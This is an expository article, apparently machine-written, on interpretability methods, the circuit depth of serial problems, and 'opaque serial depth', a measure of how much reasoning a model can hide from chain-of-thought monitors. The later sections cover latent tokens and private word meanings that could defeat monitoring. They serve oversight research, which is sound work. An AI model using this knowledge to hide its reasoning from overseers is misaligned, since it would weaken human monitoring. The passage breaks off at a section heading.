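# Interpreting Silent Reasoning on Problems That Need Many Sequential Steps

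## How a language model computes, and how its activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from all the text before it. When given an arithmetic problem, it can write out its steps before answering, or it can answer immediately. If it answers immediately, the only trace of any steps it took is in the numbers the network computed along the way, which are called activations. Interpretability research tries to find out what activations represent and what they do. Arithmetic and logic problems are convenient for this research because anyone who can solve them knows beforehand which intermediate results to look for.

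### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. How the input is split depends on the model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The Qwen2.5 models studied in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) make every digit a separate token, so "15" becomes "1" followed by "5".

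The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and sends it up through a stack of layers. The vector at a token's position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a layer ℓ does this:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

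h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Attn stands for attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns weights only to that position and earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, its final value is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers, and old results can remain in it long after they are last used.

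After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To produce longer text, the system appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

### Why results move only upward

Suppose a model has 40 layers, and layer 20 has produced a useful result at some position. Layers 21 to 40 can use it, both at that position and, through attention, at later ones. Layer 5 cannot use it at any position, because attention in layer 5 reads only the output of layer 4. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) draws this as a grid, with layers running up and tokens running to the right. Inside a transformer, a path of computation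 can go up or right but not down.

Extra positions therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. According to *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), this is true of the meaningless "filler" tokens that researchers have tried adding to the input before the answer.

Later layers can pass their results back to earlier layers only through text. Each token the model outputs is fed back into the first layer at a new position, and every layer can then work on it. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is its chain of thought (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the CoT as the model's working memory, which a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through. Complexity theory can make "sufficiently long" exact by measuring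 the depth of a computation.

### A running example

Take the problem

((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) ÷ 2

Adding gives 12, multiplying gives 36, subtracting gives 30, and halving gives the answer, 15. The numbers 12, 36 and 30 are intermediate values, which appear in neither the question nor the answer.

A model that is allowed to write out its steps can write "7 + 5 = 12", then "12 × 3 = 36", and so on. When it has to produce 36, the 12 is already in its input, so all 40 layers are available for a single multiplication. Each operation starts again at the first layer, so a problem with a hundred operations would need more text but not more layers.

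In the setting researchers call no-CoT, the model must answer "15" immediately, without writing out the steps. If it follows the same steps internally, the multiplication has to happen in layers above those that did the addition, the subtraction above those, and the division higher still, and the model has only a fixed number of layers for all of this. Some of the work can happen at earlier positions in the text. The state at the first closing bracket can already hold 12, since 7 and 5 come before it, but not 36, because "× 3" comes later. Working at an earlier position doesn't reduce the number of layers needed, though. If layer 10 finished the addition there, the multiplication would still have to happen above layer 10.

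A correct "15" doesn't prove that the model took this route. It might have halved the terms first, computing 12 × 1.5 − 3, and gone through 18 without ever forming 36 or 30. The output is the same either way, so finding out which route the model took requires examining its activations.

### Two forms of latent reasoning

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a model carries out in its activations instead of in text. It comes in two forms, which call for somewhat different methods.

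In one form, all the reasoning happens within a single forward pass, as in the no-CoT case above. Ordinary models already do some of this. Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, do more of it because they run some of their layers several times before producing a token. For example, the layers that added 7 and 5 on the first loop could multiply the result by 3 on the second. The technique may have reached commercial systems. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that *The Information*, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI used it in its Astra model.

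In the other form, the model runs several passes and uses the final vector from each pass as the input to the next, instead of choosing a word. These vectors are called latent tokens, and Coconut and CODI are the best-known designs that use them. Like a written word, a latent token carries information from the last layer back to the first, but people can't read it directly.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) calls methods that repeat layers "depth-based" and methods that add latent tokens "width-based"; other papers use "vertical" and "horizontal". The distinction affects where to look for the 36. Within one pass, it could be at any layer and any of a dozen or so positions. With latent tokens, the obvious first place to check is the vector that the model passes along, though the model may still do several steps inside one pass or spread a value over more than one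 vector.

### The logit lens

The cheapest way to read an activation is to borrow the model's own output layer. Normally the unembedding runs once, at the top. The logit lens runs it early, on the residual stream at some middle layer:

logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The result ranks tokens as the model would if the remaining layers added nothing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced the method in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the early readings converge fairly steadily on the final answer.

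*J-Space* (2026), an article for a general audience, includes a small demonstration on an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Lower layers yield fillers such as "been" and "not". After layer 26, the top tokens include "legs" and "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Eight" appears at layer 29.

For the running example, one would apply the lens at the last position of the prompt and look for 12, 36, 30 and 15 in that order. If "36" appeared at layer 20, it would mean that the state there leans towards the output "36", in the format the model uses for output, but not that layer 21 uses it. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. Failing to find 36 is therefore also weak evidence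 that the model did not compute it, since a middle layer may store it in a form that the output layer cannot translate.

Multi-digit numbers are harder to find when a model uses single-digit tokens. There is no token "36" to look for, only "3" and "6", and both already appear in the question.

Newer lenses are meant to improve the translation. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate steps even more than the plain version does. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead uses an activation's average effect on the model's current and later outputs.

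### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from a model's activations. To look for the second intermediate value in problems of the form ((a + b) × c − d) ÷ e, a researcher could generate thousands of them, run the model on each, save the activation at one layer and position, and label it with the true value of (a + b) × c. The researcher would then train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can detect information in any format the model uses, provided the probe is of a type that can read that format. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tried to read the result a model was about to write at each step of its chain of thought. A linear probe did poorly, while a logistic probe and a small neural network both reached about 92 percent accuracy in the top layers.

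High accuracy shows that the value can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model computed it, because the probe may be doing the arithmetic. The sum of two numbers is a linear function of them, so if an activation holds only copies of the 7 and the 5, even the simplest probe can learn to add them and output 12. A standard safeguard is the control task, in which the experimenter trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. This detects probes that memorise, but not probes that add.

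Merin shows that such copies are common but that probes miss them. The experiment took word problems and made ten versions of each, identical except for one digit of one number. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe read that digit correctly 12 to 27 percent of the time across four models, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A probe that first subtracted everything the ten versions had in common averaged 79 to 88 percent in three of the models and over 90 percent in the fourth, so a failed probe does not establish that a value is absent. Changing an irrelevant number or a colour word also left a trace at that token, so a successful probe may be reading information copied from the question.

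### Activation patching

Unlike lenses and probes, which only observe activations, activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run to test whether the answer changes.

The method uses two problems, a source and a target, and runs the model three times. Here the source is ((7 + 9) × 3 − 6) ÷ 2, which goes through 16, 48 and 42 to 21, and the target is the original problem, whose answer is 15. The first run processes the source and saves its activations. The second processes the target as normal. The third processes the target again, but overwrites the residual stream at one chosen layer and position with the vector saved from the source. If the answer changes from 15 to 21, that vector carried information that distinguishes the two problems, and the layers above used it.

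The vector could have carried the 16, the 48, the finished 21 or just a copy of the 9. A better choice of target narrows this down. Suppose the target multiplies by 5, so that its own answer is 27, and the patch goes in at the last position. If the vector carried the sum 16, the later layers should produce (16 × 5 − 6) ÷ 2 = 37. If it carried 48 or any later result, they should produce 21. A copied 9 would also lead to 37, so this test still can't distinguish the copied operand from the sum.

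Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts, and that the direction of the copying matters. Patching from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose we spoil the example by changing 7 and 5 to 2 and 1, then restore only the vector that carries the 7. The sum becomes 8 and the answer becomes 9 instead of 15, so a careless reader would conclude that the 7 plays no part.

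Negative results can also mislead because some networks contain backup components that take over when a patch disables the usual ones. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups restored about 70 percent of the lost effect.

Experimenters often patch only part of the vector, such as a direction that a probe has found, and this can also produce a false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that such a direction can combine one that differs between the prompts but affects nothing with an unrelated one that affects the output but plays no role in the task. Patching the combined direction changes the answer, even though the model never used that direction to represent the value.

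### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A value is present if someone can recover it from the activations. The model uses that value if changing it changes the answer as the arithmetic predicts. For example, replacing the 36 with 48 should change the model's answer to 21.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) distinguished what probes can decode from what the model uses. It studied very small transformers that had learned to close nested brackets, as in "([{}])". Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, at least roughly (a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task). Removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking one attention link, from the closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match, cut accuracy on long-distance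 pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. The models probably still use depth, since further interventions suggested that it helps direct the attention. The removal result therefore shows only that the models can do without those directions in the residual stream.

A model can use a value at one position and no longer use it at a later one, even though a probe can still read it there. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to work out the country but never writes it. At an earlier position, swapping only the part of the state that encodes the country changed the answer far more often than swapping a random part. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could identify the country with at least 92 percent accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the entire state there had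 no effect.

Patching activations can also change a model's answer where probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision transformers that count objects in a picture. In the middle layers, patching the positions of the objects flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from those positions, but patching them had no effect.

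## What makes a problem serial

The serial depth of a problem is the smallest number of steps that must follow one another, however much work the solver does in parallel. For the running example, ((7 + 5) × 3 − 6) ÷ 2, it is at most three, although working through the expression as written takes four steps in a row. A solver that can do several operations at once can first compute 7 + 5, 3 ÷ 2 and 6 ÷ 2, then multiply 12 by 1.5 to get 18, then subtract 3. This route takes five operations instead of four but finishes one step earlier.

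### Depth, work and difficulty

Complexity theory makes the idea exact with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates joined by wires, without loops, in which each gate performs one simple operation on the values that reach it. The number of gates is the circuit's size, which measures total work. The number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output is its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that with one processor per gate, running time is proportional to depth. The depth of a problem is the depth of the shallowest circuit that solves it. Any circuit that solves the problem therefore gives an upper limit on its depth. Proving a lower limit is far harder, because the proof has to rule out every shallower circuit.

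Without a limit on size, no problem would count as serial, because a circuit could contain a table of every possible input and its answer. Complexity theorists therefore allow only circuits whose size grows polynomially with the input length n, like n² or n³, and not exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Whether a problem is serial also depends on how quickly the depth grows as the inputs get longer. A single instance is not enough to measure this, because a circuit that always outputs 15 solves the running example in no steps.

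Problems that require the same total work can differ in depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but a solver can fill in many blanks in the easy puzzles independently, so extra processors help. In the hard puzzle, the blanks depend on each other, so most of the extra processors would have to wait.

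Depth is also different from difficulty for people. Adding a thousand ten-digit numbers by hand is tedious, but it takes only ten rounds if the numbers are added in pairs, with all the pairs in a round added at the same time. Tracing signals through a large circuit of AND and OR gates is easy at every step, yet it is the standard example of a problem that seems to allow no parallel shortcut. The length of a written solution is also a poor guide to depth, because text puts steps one after another whether or not they depend on each other.

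### Sixteen shuffles

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone shuffles them 16 times. Each shuffle is a permutation, a fixed rule for rearranging the five positions. The problem is to work out where each cup ends up.

The order of the shuffles matters. Let A swap the first two cups, and let B move the first cup to the end. Starting from abcde, A then B gives acdeb, while B then A gives cbdea. This seems to mean that a solver must combine the shuffles one at a time from the beginning, the first with the second, then the result with the third, and so on, for 15 steps.

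The shuffles must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. A solver can combine shuffles 1 and 2, shuffles 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time. This reduces 16 shuffles to eight, and further rounds reduce them to four, then two, then one. This still takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 combinations, but they fit into four rounds, and a thousand shuffles would take ten rounds.

More memory can reduce the number of rounds further. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a table of all pairs of shuffles has 14,400 entries. A table of all groups of four has about 207 million, and with it the solver needs two rounds. Without a limit on size, the solver could combine all 16 shuffles in one lookup, but the table would need about 2 × 10³³ entries.

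For some problems of this kind, the number of rounds need not grow. To add a long list of numbers modulo 7, a solver can ignore the order and total everything at once, provided it has gates that can count many inputs. Shuffles of three or four cups also need only a constant number of rounds, because they break down into a few stages in which order does not matter. Shuffles of five cups do not break down this way, and nobody has found a constant-depth method for them. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) gives a general theory for finite automata, which are machines that read inputs one at a time and are always in one of finitely many states. A transformer can simulate T steps of such a machine with far fewer than T layers, and for some machines the number of layers does not depend on T. Transformers trained in the ordinary way find such shortcuts.

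### Squaring again and again

If we start with 2 and repeatedly square the result, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, we get 4, 16, 25 (from 256), 9 (from 625) and 4 (from 81). Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, so the final 4 is the remainder when 2³² is divided by 77.

Grouping does not help here as it did with the cups, because combining two squarings in advance gives "raise to the fourth power", which still takes two squarings. But someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip nearly all the work. By Fermat's little theorem, 2⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, and 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. Since 30 is a multiple of both 6 and 10, 2³⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 77. The solver can therefore reduce the exponent 32 modulo 30, which leaves 2² = 4.

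For a million squarings with a modulus of about 600 digits, someone who knows the factors needs about 20 squarings to reduce the exponent and roughly 2,000 more to finish. As far as anyone knows, everyone else needs the full million. Cryptographers rely on this difference. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states the underlying conjecture that n squarings take close to n steps in a row, even with polynomially many processors. The conjecture has technical conditions, for instance that the modulus is a product of two suitably large primes, and 77 is far too small to qualify. With modulus 77, the sequence returns to 4 after four further squarings, so anyone who notices the loop can work out that the thousandth result is 9.

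Depth therefore depends on what the solver already knows, so nobody can tell from the wording of a question how deep it is for a particular solver. Supplying the factors changes neither the sequence nor the answer, but it makes a much shallower circuit possible. A neural network can store this kind of knowledge in its weights, as a person memorises the multiplication table. Someone who has memorised 7 × 8 gets the product in one step, while a child who hasn't may need seven additions.

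### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but its input can grow. Theorists therefore ask which problems a circuit can solve if its depth stays constant however long the input gets. The answer depends on the gates. A majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, adds considerable power because it lets a circuit count. These are the classes that matter here, all with circuits of polynomial size:

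| Class | Gates and depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs; constant depth | Does a list contain a duplicate? |
| TC0 | The same plus majority gates; constant depth | Is the number of ones odd? |
| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs; depth grows like log n | Composing permutations of five objects |
| NC | Gates with at most two inputs; depth grows like a power of log n | Is there a route from A to B through one-way streets? |
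| P | No separate limit on depth | What does a given circuit output? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Between neighbouring rows, the only gap anyone has proved is the one between AC0 and TC0.

Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is complete for NC1, meaning that constant-depth circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. If a TC0 circuit could solve this problem, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Circuit evaluation is complete for P in a similar sense.

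Researchers apply the word "serial" to different rows of this table. Li and colleagues call permutation composition inherently serial because constant depth does not seem to be enough to compute it. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call a problem serial only if it lies outside NC, so by their definition permutation composition is parallel.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier result that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the model stores each number with precision that grows like log n bits, where n is the input length. This is just enough to represent a position in the input or to average evenly over all positions. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can compose permutations of five objects at every length.

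The limit depends on numerical precision. Li and colleagues show that if the number of bits stays constant, as it does on real hardware, the limit drops to AC0, and the model cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string has an odd number of ones. In their practical example, the 16-bit format that Llama 2 uses has no number between 256 and 258, so the model cannot average evenly over 257 tokens. If a machine rounds after every addition, as real machines do, the TC0 limit holds for fixed-point numbers with log n bits, but they left open whether it holds for floating-point numbers of that precision.

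### What written steps add

Written steps raise these limits, and how far depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal found that a number of steps proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, and therefore to compose permutations. A polynomial number of steps gives exactly the class P.

Li and colleagues prove their version by construction. For any circuit with T gates, the transformer writes T tokens, one per gate. For each token, attention fetches the two input values, the MLP computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down. That output then becomes part of the model's input, so the model can use its full depth again for the next gate. A transformer of constant depth can therefore evaluate a circuit of any depth.

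Very short chains add little computational power. If the model writes only ten yes-or-no tokens, there are 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one that is consistent with the model's choices. Li and colleagues find that the problem stays within TC0 when the chain's length grows like log n, because the number of possible chains then grows only polynomially.

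All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised normalisation step. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length and store the circuit's wiring in that transformer's position embeddings.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch, with and without written steps. On permutations of five objects, models without written steps mostly scored about 20 percent, the same as guessing among five numbers. Models with written steps solved the task once their depth passed a small threshold. To test whether the steps helped only by providing more training data, the experimenters trained other models to predict the same partial results without reading them back. These models did worse, which suggests that feeding the results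 back into the first layer itself matters.

Their squaring task is weaker evidence about depth. The modulus was a prime p below 1,000, and anyone can reduce the exponent modulo p − 1, so the shortcut from the previous example needed no secret. The models without written steps still had difficulty, so training can fail on a problem even when a much shallower solution exists.

The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow longer, not at any particular length. A 40-layer model that spent two layers on each round of the tree could in principle compose 2²⁰ permutations, about a million, so the gap between TC0 and NC1 cannot explain why such a model fails on 16. A long chain of squarings is different because the known methods need a number of rounds that grows with the number of squarings rather than with its logarithm.

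### The conjectures at the end of 2026

Apart from the AC0 limit, the negative results above rest on the conjectures that TC0 differs from NC1 and that circuits of small depth cannot solve every problem in P. Both conjectures still appear to be unproved, although AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory in 2026.

In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving superpolynomial lower bounds for TC0 circuits as a central open problem and noted that strong bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. Studying neural networks directly does not avoid the difficulty. A few ReLU units, the standard building blocks of simple networks, can imitate a threshold gate, so a comparable lower bound for those networks would also give one for threshold circuits. In August, Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic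 Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* that a certain function needs nearly n³ wires, but the proof covers only circuits of depth two.

The results from AI laboratories concern other questions. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) discusses the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, which include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a conjecture about how well fast algorithms can approximate hard optimisation problems. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs on 23 November that VP differs from VNP. The VP versus VNP question is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and concerns how much arithmetic certain polynomials require, not how much of that arithmetic has to happen in sequence.

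Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a proof, inside an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, that any circuit that checks a list for duplicates needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a. Earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems were linear. But the new bound is on size, and checking for duplicates needs little depth, because a circuit can compare all pairs at once and then check whether any match.

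A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ may be closer than it seems. Theorists have shown that it would be enough to prove that, for one fixed ε > 0, evaluating Boolean formulas takes at least n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth. If the two classes are instead equal, then constant-depth circuits for composing permutations exist, but they may be far too large or intricate for training to find.

### How serial mathematics and logic are

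A problem can be hard without needing many sequential steps. A mathematician can simply recall that there are five groups of order 8. To find the two-digit numbers whose squares end in the number itself, a solver can run a short test on all 90 candidates in parallel, which gives 25 and 76. By contrast, the only known way to square a number a million times modulo a large number with unknown factors is a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

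Logic problems also vary in how serial they are. With ten true-or-false variables, a solver can check all 1,024 rows of the truth table in parallel. The table grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for larger problems the total work becomes an obstacle before depth does. In chains of simple implications, such as "A implies B" and "B implies C", a solver can join neighbouring links into longer ones, as with the shuffles, so the number of rounds grows slowly with the chain's length. Rules with several premises, such as "if B and C, then D", are harder to shorten because a solver must establish both B and C before using the rule to derive D. Merrill and Sabharwal list satisfiability for rules of this type among the problems complete for P.

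Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that mathematical question answering is probably serial in their strong sense. A school word problem is a graph of quantities in which each depends on earlier ones, and evaluating arbitrary graphs of this kind is P-complete. They acknowledge that this describes the worst case, and that a parallel method may handle most instances that occur in practice. This caveat matters a lot for school problems, which usually take only a handful of steps even if the class as a whole has unlimited depth.

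Their empirical evidence comes from experiments by others. On four sets of competition problems, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. One would expect this if later steps build on earlier results, which separate short attempts cannot share. However, the comparison does not measure depth, because a long chain may also contain several failed approaches written one after another, which is wide search in serial form. Voting is also a weak way to use parallel work, since the attempts exchange nothing until the end.

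Checking a written derivation takes far fewer sequential steps than finding it. Given the sequence 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, a checker can verify all the squarings at the same time, because each one needs only the number before it. The same holds for a formal proof whose lines cite earlier lines. Solvers can also cite a proved theorem in one step, as the solver who knew Fermat's theorem did with the thirtieth power of 2.

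## How much serial computation a model can do out of sight

The theorems about circuits describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Overseeing a particular model requires knowing the longest chain of dependent steps it can carry out before it has to write something people can read. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to calculate this length in March 2026. Six months later, a public argument about an OpenAI model centered on the same quantity.

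### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Korbak and colleagues build on the point that information can pass from a transformer's later layers back to its earlier ones only through the text it writes. They argue that on hard enough tasks, a transformer must therefore use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property.

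The architecture guarantees only that the model writes something. Whether people can understand it has to be tested, because a model could in principle give words private meanings, such as using "spider" to mean 36. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't do this, because they learned to write by predicting human text and mostly still use words as people do. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer might weaken that tendency.

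Models also write out a good deal of reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity, since further training could remove a habit but not a limit of the architecture. The necessity argument also doesn't cover reasoning short enough to fit into one forward pass, so a chain of thought can look harmless while the part that matters happens in the activations. It is therefore important to know how much reasoning fits into one pass, which the phrase "sufficiently long" leaves unspecified.

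### Counting the levels

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do put a number on it. They treat everything the model computes while answering, across all its forward passes, as one large circuit, and mark the nodes that people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. From each readable node u, they search back along the wires and stop each branch where it meets another readable node. The part in between computes some function f(u) of the readable nodes where the search stopped. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest such function:

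opaque serial depth = maximum over readable nodes u of Depth(f(u))

Depth here means circuit depth, as in complexity theory, and the circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. When a model reasons in text, if you trace the computation back from any token, you stop at the tokens before it. The opaque depth is therefore that of a single forward pass, however long the chain of thought is.

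The gates in these circuits work on numbers of fixed precision instead of single bits. Each gate takes one level and can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger of them, or apply a simple function to one number. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n levels, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. That takes two levels. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four inputs by weights (one level), adds the products (two levels) and applies a ReLU (one level), which takes four. The output unit multiplies (one level) and adds (two levels), which takes three. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With a million units in each hidden layer, the network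 would do vastly more arithmetic, but the total would rise only to 45, because each sum would take 20 levels instead of two.

### The bounds for Gemma 3

The same count, done by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, gives these figures at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
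| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly affects the bound. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds 40 levels.

All four figures are upper bounds, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the levels of one circuit for each model, and a shallower circuit may exist. They also published a program that automatically counts levels from a network's code. Its counts are about 28 percent higher than the hand counts, because it misses some ways of merging operations.

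The bounds also don't depend on what a model has learned to do with its depth, so a Gemma model with random weights has the same bound as the trained one. In the 27B model, each layer accounts for about 188 levels, many of them used to add up long lists of products inside matrix multiplications. If the model needs one whole layer to add 7 and 5, that step uses 188 levels, so the model could silently do far fewer than 11,662 arithmetic steps, and the actual number has to be measured.

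A bound is more useful for ruling out computations. If the conjecture about repeated squaring is right, no Gemma 3 model could do a million squarings modulo a suitably large number in one pass, however it was trained, unless its weights contained that number's factors.

### Other architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how opaque depth grows in other designs. In this table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the activations and K the number of latent tokens. Only the prompt and the text the model writes count as readable.

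| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in latent tokens | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of unreadable vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes a state from each token to the next instead of using attention. A path through it still goes only up through the layers or right to later tokens, but each step to the right now adds a serial step, so the number of tokens, T, is added to the number of layers, L. Latent tokens also let a path return to the first layer, which multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of latent tokens. If a model can read vectors that humans can't interpret from a memory, process them and store the result, the chain of serial computation can continue from one conversation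 to the next.

Some recurrent networks have less serial depth than their step-by-step design suggests. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) gives the example of Mamba, a recurrent design whose steps a circuit can regroup and run largely in parallel. Because depth is measured on the shallowest circuit that can do the computation, Mamba's is only moderately greater than that of a comparable transformer.

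Low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that the readable text explains the model's reasoning, either. Text diffusion models write a whole draft at once and revise it over several rounds. If every draft counts as readable, the model's opaque depth is the depth of a single round. But if one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next contains "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why.

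### Redwood's rule and formula

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which nodes are readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a fixed rule that a developer can apply before training a model. A node counts as readable only if:

- the model learned to produce its output there by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images;
- the node can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few control tokens with known meanings;
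- nobody has altered the model to treat those tokens as a code for another kind of data, such as activations.

These conditions also imply that training must not send gradients back through the node. A training algorithm uses gradients to adjust each number in a network. Gradients are blocked when a model picks a word, but they can pass through a latent token. Training can therefore shape the token's vector into whatever helps the next pass, whether or not it means anything to people.

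Under the rule, whether tokens count as readable depends on where they come from, so a chain of thought still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Redwood accepts this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be.

The two definitions give different results for models that feed back a blend of several likely words instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blends as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood would not, because such blends never appeared in the text the model learned from. Over a thousand steps, this decision changes the opaque depth by a factor of a thousand.

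For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The half-brackets mean rounding up. Width is the number of entries in the residual stream vector and length is the number of tokens. The 17 is made up of 2 for an MLP four times as wide as the stream, 7 for attention heads of size 128, and 8 for everything else. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷) comes to

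60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

If the model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth doubles to 10,320. If it takes six latent steps in a row instead of writing six words, the depth rises from 5,160 to 6 × 5,160 = 30,960.

Absolute depth figures depend heavily on how operations are counted. Redwood's gates can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can multiply, add and apply a ReLU. Counted this way, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490. Ratios between models counted by the same method are more informative, and Redwood suggests that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

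Even so, the count can overstate how much reasoning a model can hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs two normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers, and each routine adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200. Each routine takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so hardly any hidden reasoning can happen in it. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition.

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, by Redwood's count. If present trends continue, depth in these models will double only every three to four years, because developers mostly add computation by letting models write more.

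### How better decoding would change the count

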